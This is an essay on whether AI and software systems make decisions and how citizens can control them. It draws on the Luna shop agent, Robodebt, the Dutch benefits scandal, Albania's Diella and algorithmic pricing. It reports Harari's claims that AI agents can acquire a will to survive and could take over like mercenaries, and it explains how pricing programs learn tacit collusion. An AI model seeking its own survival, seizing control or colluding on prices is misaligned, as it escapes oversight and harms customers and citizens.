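# Democratic control of decision-making systems that have no conscious experience

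## What does it mean for a system without experience to make a decision?

A decision system is software, along with any people and rules attached to it, that selects among outcomes affecting others. Tax offices use such systems to choose whom to audit, insurers to set prices, and online platforms to decide whose posts reach an audience. The software probably feels nothing. Democratic control means that citizens, directly or through representatives and courts, can set the system's aims, learn and contest what it does, and change or stop it. Philosophers and lawyers argue over how much of that power citizens can keep as software takes on larger decisions. They also disagree on the more basic question of whether the software makes decisions at all or only carries out the decisions of the people who built and run it.

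That argument can be applied to a dismissal in San Francisco in August 2026. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, had signed a three-year lease on a shop and handed it to Luna, an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools). Luna's tools are email, a phone line, security cameras, internet access and a company card. The lab gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. By August it had made sales but no profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. One employee lost the job after turning up late for 17 of 23 shifts.

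*AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the firing to the AI without further explanation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training, but took no step against the worker's contract. Eventually Andon Labs intervened, told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment. People at the lab, which was the worker's legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

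Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, describes its AI-run businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That describes the dismissal poorly but fits the shop's ordinary weeks better. In *On Running a Real Business*, a statement about its own work, the agent Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals for art, and changes to the employees' schedule, and says no human approved them first. If the agent's own account is right, something other than a person at the lab selected the seafood and the shifts.

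### Intelligence, agency and experience

Arguments about such cases often conflate intelligence, agency and experience, probably because the three occur together in people. Intelligence is skill at cognitive tasks. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that it is best understood as a cluster of separate capacities, so a system can be excellent at mathematics but very poor at reading faces. Agency is the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. An entity has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that entity, meaning that it feels as well as processes information.

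Intelligence, agency and conscious experience need not occur together. A chess program has a great deal of one kind of intelligence, little scope to act and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. A cat feels pain and chases mice but cannot do arithmetic. A supermarket chain pursues profit for decades without any conscious experience.

List distinguishes agency from experience on the grounds that experience is first-personal, while an outside observer can study agency because it consists in how an entity's states work together to produce behaviour. Proof that an entity acts on goals therefore doesn't show whether it feels anything, and proof that it feels nothing wouldn't rule out its having goals.

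For List, an intentional agent is an entity, in some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

1. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
3. It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

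Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. None of them requires feelings or a sense of right and wrong. List uses *moral agent* to mean an intentional agent that can also recognise reasons of right and wrong and act on them, and he thinks non-human animals can be intentional agents without being moral agents.

The thermostat is an awkward case for this definition. A metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, a dial holds the target, and a switch turns on the boiler. On a generous reading, these are a belief, a goal and an action. List does not discuss thermostats, but he says that some simple systems are probably better viewed as advanced tools. If the definition excludes thermostats, it is because a sentence or two of physics explains everything they do, and describing what they "want" adds nothing.

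Whether a trading program makes decisions depends on how it works. A program with a single rule, to sell when the price drops below a set figure, no more makes decisions than a thermostat does. A more complex program might forecast prices from incoming data, keep track of its own holdings, and learn from past trades how to place orders that raise its returns. This program meets the three conditions for making decisions, even though it deals only with trading, because it has states that track the market and can be wrong about it, an objective, and a means of acting. A rival will predict its trades better by considering its objective than by working through its code.

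Companies meet the conditions more fully. Their accounts and forecasts represent the world, their plans set targets, and their staff and contracts carry out the plans. List says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

Luna meets them too, with a qualification. It gets information from camera feeds, emails and stored notes, the lab gave it the goal of making a profit, and it can act through the card and the phone line. But the attendance policy was in its memory for months without affecting what it did, and a representation that fails to guide action when it matters is a poor sort of belief. List allows agents to vary a great deal in sophistication, so Luna seems to be an agent, though an inconsistent one. Its underlying model has also changed. In August, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by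 2 December the screen in the shop showed Claude Fable 5.2, according to a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. The name "Luna" therefore refers, oddly, to an arrangement of model, memory, tools and instructions, which lasts when the model is replaced, much as a firm outlasts its staff.

### Why the goals might be more than a figure of speech

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the "beliefs" of a company or a program are a manner of speaking. List's answer, which he states for organised groups, goes as follows:

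- *Premise 1.* To make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups, we cannot do without treating them as intentional agents.
- *Premise 2.* If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has that property.
- *Conclusion.* We have provisional grounds for thinking that these groups really are intentional agents.

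Premise 2 comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity or electromagnetic fields, which is a good reason to think both are real. That reason is provisional, because a better theory might do without them. Premise 1 rests on the practice of social scientists. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The argument does not imply that every crowd is an agent. Nobody explains anything by ascribing goals to the group of pedestrians who happen to be on a street. Workers on strike do have goals, but List attributes the agency to the individual strikers, who are acting together.

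Applied to software instead of the group, Premise 1 becomes an empirical claim that has to be tested for each system. It is false of the thermostat. It currently seems true of a trading program that has learned its own methods, though a critic could say it only seems true because people understand so little about how such programs work internally.

How much that criticism matters depends on a disagreement between List and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the "physical stance" toward a volcano, reasoning from causes and laws of nature. We take the "intentional stance" toward a person or a complex animal, assuming that it has beliefs and goals, working out what it ought to do given those, and predicting that it will do it. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is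 an intentional system, and there is no further fact about whether it is an agent. List thinks there is a further fact, which is whether it satisfies the three conditions for agency. In his view, successful prediction is good evidence that it does, but that evidence could be misleading.

The difference matters most for systems that produce fluent text, since fluent text invites people to read a mind into it. On List's view, an engineer could look inside Luna, find nothing that tracked the stock or the profit target, and show that the talk of goals had been a mistake. On Dennett's view, if the predictions kept coming out right, the engineer would have shown no such thing. (In practice people switch stances as they go. Luna's orders make sense as attempts to fill a shop with things that customers will buy. Its months of inaction make more sense as a fault in how the software retrieves old notes.)

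Companies and states can make decisions without having minds of their own, and those decisions need not match the opinions of all or even most of their members. A licensing board with three members, for example, might have to grant a licence if the building is safe, the applicant is solvent and the neighbours have had notice. If the board votes on each condition separately and then applies the rule, it can grant a licence that most of its members would have refused.

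| | Building safe? | Applicant solvent? | Neighbours notified? | Grant the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | **Yes** |

Every member thinks the board should refuse the licence, but the board grants it. Suppose instead that all three members doubt only the safety of the building. Each again thinks the board should refuse, and this time the board refuses. The members' opinions on the licence are the same in both cases but the board's decision differs, so no rule could compute the decision from those opinions alone. List draws on general theorems of this kind, some from earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A board's decision can have recorded reasons and affect the applicant even if no member thought it was the best one.

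### The objection that people made all the decisions already

Software differs from a licensing board in that somebody built it. Andon Labs chose profit as Luna's goal and Anthropic trained the model, so perhaps Luna's decisions are indirectly theirs.

List replies with an analogy. Parents do a great deal to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a separate agent, and we do not normally hold the parents responsible for what the child does. A place in an agent's causal history does not by itself make its actions yours. Designers and operators answer for a system to the extent that they played a relevant part, by knowingly operating it, authorising its use or designing it. (Whether this can leave harms for which nobody fairly answers, so-called responsibility gaps, is a further question.)

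A reviewer of List's paper pointed out that nothing like the theorems about groups exists for AI. List concedes this but denies that he needs such a theorem. The members' attitudes and the board's rules together fix what the board decides, so there is a real worry that its decisions reduce to those attitudes. The theorems answer that worry. People cause an AI system's states, but their attitudes don't fix those states in the same way. This seems right, and the shop supports it. Blooloop quotes the lab's blog as saying that it gave Luna the store to "do whatever it wanted with it". Nobody at Andon Labs had a plan to stock tinned seafood that the software then carried out.

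The comparison with parents is much weaker when it comes to control. Operators can directly set the goals of a system like Luna, read its memory, and replace its model with a newer one, while parents can do none of this to a child. So the comparison may show that the system made the selection itself, but it does not show that the system held the power.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives a test for whether a system is just a tool or has power itself. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. A system that only applies rules people programmed into it may be just a tool, and those it affects are really subject to the people who put it in place. The case is different when a system's behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates at a speed and scale that its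 makers cannot effectively control. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already meet the test and have power over their users.

The test gives different results for different decisions by Luna. The dismissal fails because people at the lab reviewed it and could have refused, so the power over the worker was the lab's. The seafood order had little effect on anyone. The changes to the staff schedule are the interesting case because they mattered to people's lives and nobody approved them in advance, though the lab could presumably have reversed them. The objection that software merely carries out human decisions is therefore true of some decisions and false of others, depending partly on how closely people choose to supervise.

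### Harari's knife

At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known popular version of the claim that AI makes decisions, in a talk recorded in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder, while AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He then told the old story of the king of the Britons, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight off the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. Harari argued that leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but miss it when they consider using AI to fight their wars.

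Harari's argument did not depend on machines having feelings, for which he said there was so far "zero evidence". The moderator, a neuroscientist, suggested that people may keep valuing human thought, just as they still enjoy the Olympics even though machines and other animals outperform the athletes. Harari replied by asking which financial adviser you would follow, a woman whose life story you can empathise with or an AI that has no emotions but gives better advice.

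Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, had already replied to an almost identical statement that Harari made in an earlier television interview. Margaryan argues that agency requires forethought, intention and the ability to monitor and reflect on oneself, which machines currently lack. Margaryan also objects that talk of AI as a rival to humans takes agency away from individuals and appears to give it to machines, when it really goes to the people who design and control the machines.

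The objection about forethought requires more than List's three conditions do, and Luna does not obviously fail it. Luna planned a shop from an empty room, which looks like some kind of forethought, but it also forgot its own attendance policy, which looks like a failure of self-monitoring. If Margaryan means capacities that show in behaviour, the verdict on current systems is mixed and may change with the next model. If the capacities have to be conscious, the objection is about experience after all and does not challenge List's account of agency.

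The point about designers is the stronger one. People make the knife, sell it, and can take it back. Harari partly makes this point himself later in the talk, when he compares AIs to immigrants whose loyalty will probably lie with a corporation or government in China or the United States. A thing can make its own choices and also work for someone, as employees do, but the comparison fits poorly with a knife that answers to nobody. The mercenary story also adds a motive that the knife did not have. In Harari's telling, the Anglo-Saxons could want a rich country for themselves, whereas Luna's instruction to make a profit came from its employer. Harari does say that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but that is a separate empirical claim, and he needs it only for the mercenary story.

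### Power, and control over it

Whether current AI has experience is open to dispute. List argued in 2021 that it does not, because consciousness occurs only in systems with highly integrated information processing and massive internal feedback, as in the mammalian cortex, and conventional computers lack these features. He presents this as an empirical premise, rests it mainly on one theory of consciousness, and allows that brain-like computers might change the answer. We can address questions about power without settling the dispute. Lazar says explicitly that the conditions for exercising power differ from those for being sentient, and Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, thinks the more likely danger is that people will steadily surrender their judgement to software that feels nothing, because its answers keep looking better. A worker fired by software for lateness loses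 the job whether or not the software has experience. But experience would affect how people ought to treat the software, since List makes experience, or the potential for it, a necessary condition of having rights for one's own sake (as opposed to the legal personhood that companies have for convenience).

Democratic control has four parts, and a tax authority that uses software to choose whom to audit can illustrate them.

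- *Setting aims.* Citizens, usually through a parliament, settle what the software is for: recovering the most money, say, or treating similar taxpayers alike.
- *Knowing.* They can find out what data it uses, whom it selects and how often it is wrong.
- *Contesting.* A person who thinks the software has singled them out wrongly can take the matter to someone with the power to reverse the decision.
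- *Changing or stopping.* If the system works badly, citizens can have it altered or switched off.

One part can exist without the others. A taxpayer might win an appeal against an audit while nobody outside the tax authority can find out why the software keeps selecting people in the same line of work. Andon Labs has all four powers over Luna, and the citizens of San Francisco have little beyond the ordinary law on shops and employment. This is probably fine for a shop that sells candles. But a tax authority can compel people, and public bodies that compel people need legitimacy. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* defines legitimacy as the property a coercive public process must have to exercise authority over people rightfully.

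Danaher also borrows terms from the debate about military robots to describe how closely people supervise a system. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. The tax software can select targets for audit, but only when an official calls for it. With a human *on the loop*, the system runs by itself and a person can override it. The software sorts through tax data continuously and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to act on them. With the human *out of the loop*, the software sends the summons with no person involved. Humans were in the loop when Luna dismissed the worker, but at most on the loop when it ordered stock.

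Danaher warns that when a system relies on factors too complex for people to understand, an official in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess it.

These terms describe what officials can do, not what citizens can do. If an official personally signs every summons but follows secret criteria that no court will examine, the system has a human in the loop and almost no democratic control. A system in which a computer imposes a fixed penalty on everyone who files late has no human in the loop. But citizens control that system rather well if parliament set the penalty in public, any taxpayer can read the rule, a court hears appeals and the next parliament can repeal it.

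## Which decisions of government do such systems already make?

A fixed penalty for late filing is about the simplest decision system a government can run. People choose the rule in advance and the software applies it, so anyone who knows the rule and the facts can work out the result. A benefit formula works the same way, however long it is.

Risk scores are harder to predict. Developers give software past cases, such as benefit claims that turned out to contain errors, and it finds which features tended to go with errors. It then scores each new claim. People still choose which features the software may use and what counts as an error, but nobody at the agency sets the weight of each feature. How much the software decides depends mostly on how the agency uses the score. The software selects whom to inspect if a high score only moves a file to the top of an inspector's pile, but it in effect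 decides who goes without money if the agency stops payments the same day.

An AI agent could in principle do the whole job of calling up the records, writing to the claimant, weighing the reply and setting the debt. Albania announced in 2025 that an AI would award all its public contracts. That would give an agent real authority over a great deal of money, but it hasn't happened.

### How far the use has spread

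The United States government publishes an inventory of its agencies' uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses, 105% more than the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives nearly the same total but puts the growth at 69%, because it starts from a higher figure for 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects both greater use of AI and more complete reporting, as well as a large increase at NASA, whose count rose by about 2,260% to 425.

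Many of these uses are back-office work. Agencies classify 445 of them, or 12%, as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are pilots or have not started. Still, the Department of Justice lists 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Social Security Administration lists 17 that support services and benefits.

Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag any use of software that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed the test to software that forms the "principal basis" for a decision, and Brookings found 32 uses that agencies then downgraded, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the software did not meet the new test. Even if the agency is right, a program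 that ranks threats can still determine which ones an officer reads first. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the safeguard information the rules require.

The inventory is a weak guide to how many decisions software makes, because it counts uses rather than decisions. A tool that summarises emails and a system that scores a million claims are one entry each. It also leaves out whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office the administration set up in 2025, did with AI. An American version of Australia's Robodebt scheme might never have appeared in it either, because the inventory covers only AI and Robodebt used simple division.

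### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with the tax office's records, which was a reasonable way to find under-reporting. The problem was how the department made the two sets of figures comparable. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The department took the tax office's figure for a longer period, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

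In a simplified example with invented figures, someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. Their income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While in work | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the person earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging imputes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person earned and reported no income while claiming, and correctly received $600. But the system uses an imputed income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by $400. Over 13 fortnights it calculates an overpayment of $5,200, although the person owes nothing.

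Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but few people on benefits have such steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that it was especially likely to give wrong results for people without standard full-time hours, and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

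Once the system found a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it. Anyone who didn't supply enough information was given a debt, which the government collected by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people would have needed payslips from many years before. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, was twice chased for more than $14,000.

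The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected income averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based on averaging.

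Compensation took far longer. A first settlement, in 2021, came to about A$112 million. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's July 2023 finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

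In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which added A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered. Those who had paid money toward an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or submit a claim for individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Justice Beach wrote that there are many documented deaths connected to the debts. The administrators expect to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

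By List's standards, the Robodebt software was no more an agent than a thermostat. Ministers and officials made one decision, which the software carried out several hundred thousand times.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from experience, without programmers specifying the changes. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The official who received a score could not see what had produced it.

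The tax authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected, and investigated them. They could label parents as fraudsters and order them to repay large sums at once, even if the parents had acted in good faith and made only a small mistake, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The tax authorities had to show that their methods paid for themselves, so they had a reason to seize money even when an accusation was wrong. When parents asked what evidence was missing, they often got no answer.

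The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. Each gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025.

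Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. If the law had asked a parent with a missing signature to sign the form, a high score would have taken up only an afternoon of that parent's time. The model selected whose forms officials searched for mistakes, and it was more likely to select foreigners.

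Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also score benefit recipients, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* One Danish system, known as "Model Abroad", uses nationality to help find people who have left the country while still claiming. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases the system opened involved no fraud, as Fortune (2024) reported. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common fraud is. If only one recipient in a thousand were cheating, a method that was right one time in ten would be far better than picking names at random. The more important questions are what an investigation does to the nine in ten who are innocent, and whether nationality is a fair reason to choose them.

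### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI-generated member called Diella. *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (The New Daily, 2025) reports that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", which Rama promised would be completely free of corruption. A week later an avatar in folk costume addressed parliament by video and said that it was constitutional, even if it was not human.

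DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, which suggests that Diella, a piece of software, cannot be a minister. Diella was not on the list when the president approved the 16-member cabinet. The decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that the software had any real role in decisions. An IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot", and it was still answering simple questions on the government's online services portal.

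In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors announced findings of rigged tenders at the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, Albania's AI minister. Two senior officials were placed under house arrest, Tirana Times reported. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the agency's director and deputy director faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, but had not yet indicted anyone. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders.

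The allegations matter for Rama's argument that software can't take bribes. This is true, but the people who maintain the software can take bribes, and they could alter the criteria it applies. A corrupt official who awards one contract leaves a signature on it, while a small change to a scoring formula could tilt hundreds of contracts and be much harder to spot.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system and said that the government was now ready to start building it. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every step but humans will still make the decisions. So more than a year after Diella was appointed to award every public contract, the software to do this did not exist, and the government had dropped the idea that software would decide. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent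 të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

The new system may involve less "human decision-making" than the phrase suggests. Rama said that Diella would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault had earlier described a similar plan, in which Diella would also help set the criteria for who may bid and a human expert would review its recommendations. These early stages settle much of a tender. If the specification calls for a machine that only one company makes, the official who later picks the winner has very little left to decide. Although Diella's title gave it no authority in 2025, an assistant without a title could have a good deal of authority in a few years if the experts rarely change its drafts.

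### Software that drafts the law

Governments also use software, or plan to use it, to draft laws and regulations. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked it for a law to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that November that Rosário had submitted the text unchanged and had not told the other councillors where it came from until after it became law. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations.

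Democratic control held up fairly well in Porto Alegre, because any councillor could read the ordinance before voting, any resident can read it now, and the council can repeal it. People can inspect the text of a law in a way that they can't inspect the weights inside a risk model. Legislators often vote on text written by others, such as civil servants and lobbyists, but they usually have some idea who wrote it and what the author wanted. Rosário's colleagues had no such information. The risk is greater with long technical regulations, where a definition or threshold from the first draft can remain because nobody had a reason to question it.

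### Policy choices that pass for settings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the income averaging proposed for Robodebt might not be consistent with the law, which called for a person's actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that legislation would have to change, but by early March the proposal going to cabinet said that no legislation was needed. According to Royal Commission passages quoted by the Federal Court, the proposal avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

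It is clearly a political question whether the state may presume what someone earned and make that person disprove it. Parliament never voted on it, because it went through as a detail of how to match two sets of data. Similarly, the political question of whether foreign parents deserve more suspicion than Dutch ones became a yes-or-no field in the Dutch risk model, and for years the public did not know that the field existed.

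Automation also spreads errors further, because a mistaken rule in software wrongs everyone who fits it, not only the people whose caseworker misunderstands the law. People then have to correct them one at a time. The Dutch compensation office had to assess nearly 70,000 parents individually. In 14,805 cases, it recognised someone as a victim after its quick first check had not. Courts have ordered the office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times.

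In both countries citizens carried the burden of proof. Australians had to explain a discrepancy that the government's own calculations had created, and Dutch parents had to supply evidence without knowing what was missing. This made the schemes cheap to run, because sending a letter takes far less work than finding out what a person really earned. It also meant that the people least able to keep old records or argue with an official were the most likely to end up paying.

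Such systems also have some benefits, though these are harder to document, partly because governments don't hold public inquiries into services that work well. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Diella, before its promotion, helped Albanians obtain state documents and reduced delays. Matching tax records against benefit claims can find real overpayments. The Australian settlement, for example, has a category for people whose debts, when officials recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had collected. Albania's planned procurement system would shift the burden of proof from companies to the state. Companies would no longer have to gather certificates to bid, because the software would fetch the information from more than 40 public registers. The Australian government could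 similarly have used its computers to look for payslips before it sent out a debt.

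## How do such systems change prices, markets and work?

In most countries no official approves the price of petrol. Customers rely on competition to keep prices down, because a station that charges too much loses business to the one across the road. Many stations now let software set their prices, so it matters to customers whether two pricing programs compete as hard as two managers would.

Economists call prices *competitive* when no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. Sellers can agree to charge more than this, which is illegal almost everywhere. They can also keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects that a cut would start a price war. This is called *tacit collusion*, and it is usually legal.

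### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, each choose a low or a high price every week. The table gives their weekly profits in thousands of euros, with A's profit first. (The figures are invented.)

| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges low** | 3, 3 | 8, 1 |
| **A charges high** | 1, 8 | 6, 6 |

In any single week, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. If they competed for only one week, both would charge the low price and each would earn 3, although each would earn 6 if both charged the high price.

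Now give each station a program that uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every situation *s*. Here the action is this week's price, and the situation is the pair of prices that the stations charged last week. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, that follows from taking that action in that situation. After each week the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

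$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

- *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate and *Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*, *a*) the new one.
- πₜ is the profit the station earned in week *t*.
- *s*′ is the situation the following week, and the "max" term is the highest entry for any action *a*′ in that situation.
- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much next week's profit counts compared with this week's.
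- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far new experience replaces the old estimate.

The program usually picks the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks a price at random to test alternatives, and it does this less often over time. Its only goal is profit, and it cannot send the other program a message.

The programs can arrive at high prices as follows.

1. At first both choose at random. Against a random rival, the low price earns 5.5 on average and the high price 3.5, so both programs start by learning to cut.
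2. As the random choices become rarer, each program's price depends more on what happened last week. Each program can then learn how the other reacts.
3. With some luck, both tables settle into the same pattern: charge high after a week in which both charged high, charge low after a week in which only one of them cut, and go back to high after a week in which both charged low.
4. Cutting no longer pays. If δ is 0.9, charging high for ever is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60. A station that cuts once gets 8, then 3 in the price war, then 6 a week again, which is worth 8 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 60 = 59.3.
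5. The programs discover this by trying it. Say that A's entry for cutting is too high, at 62, and α is 0.2. A cuts, earns 8, and moves to a situation where its best entry is 57. The new entry is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × (8 + 0.9 × 57) = 61.46. If nothing else changes, the entry falls below 60 after seven such attempts, and A then cuts only when it is experimenting.

Each program's retaliation gives the other a reason to keep its price high. Step 3 is the doubtful one, because a pattern in which both always charge low prices would also sustain itself. The arithmetic shows only that high prices can last once the programs reach them.

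### The founding simulation and its critics

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that learning programs do reach prices above the competitive level, at least in a simulated market. Each of two programs chose from 15 prices and kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price it could charge after each pair of previous prices. The economists scored profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the programs scored between 70% and 90%. In a representative setting, the score was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

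To check whether prices were high simply because the programs had learned badly, the economists waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the economists set the discount factor at 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the score fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. One would expect these results if the prospect of retaliation was keeping prices high.

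However, the programs learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle at mid-range settings. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute, and the programs would set many random prices along the way.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that Q-learning programs can also get stuck at high prices without any retaliation. Suppose that every entry starts at zero and that both programs happen to charge the high price in every week of the experimental phase. Their entries for the high price grow, while those for the low price stay at zero because neither program has tried it. Once the experiments end, both charge the high price for ever, even though undercutting would be more profitable. This outcome has a probability above zero, but the same accident can lock in the competitive price.

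Economists call this "spurious" collusion. Customers pay the same as they would under genuine collusion, but it is probably more fragile, because a competitor with a better program could charge less and take the business.

Ordinary pricing software might raise prices simply by misjudging demand. Many programs estimate how demand responds to price and then choose the most profitable price. If two rivals' prices tend to rise together and each program omits the other's price from its estimate, each will underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple programs of this type can systematically raise prices without threats or punishments.

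Critics object that the 2020 result depends on the program and its settings. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices, and cites work in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding once they experimented enough.

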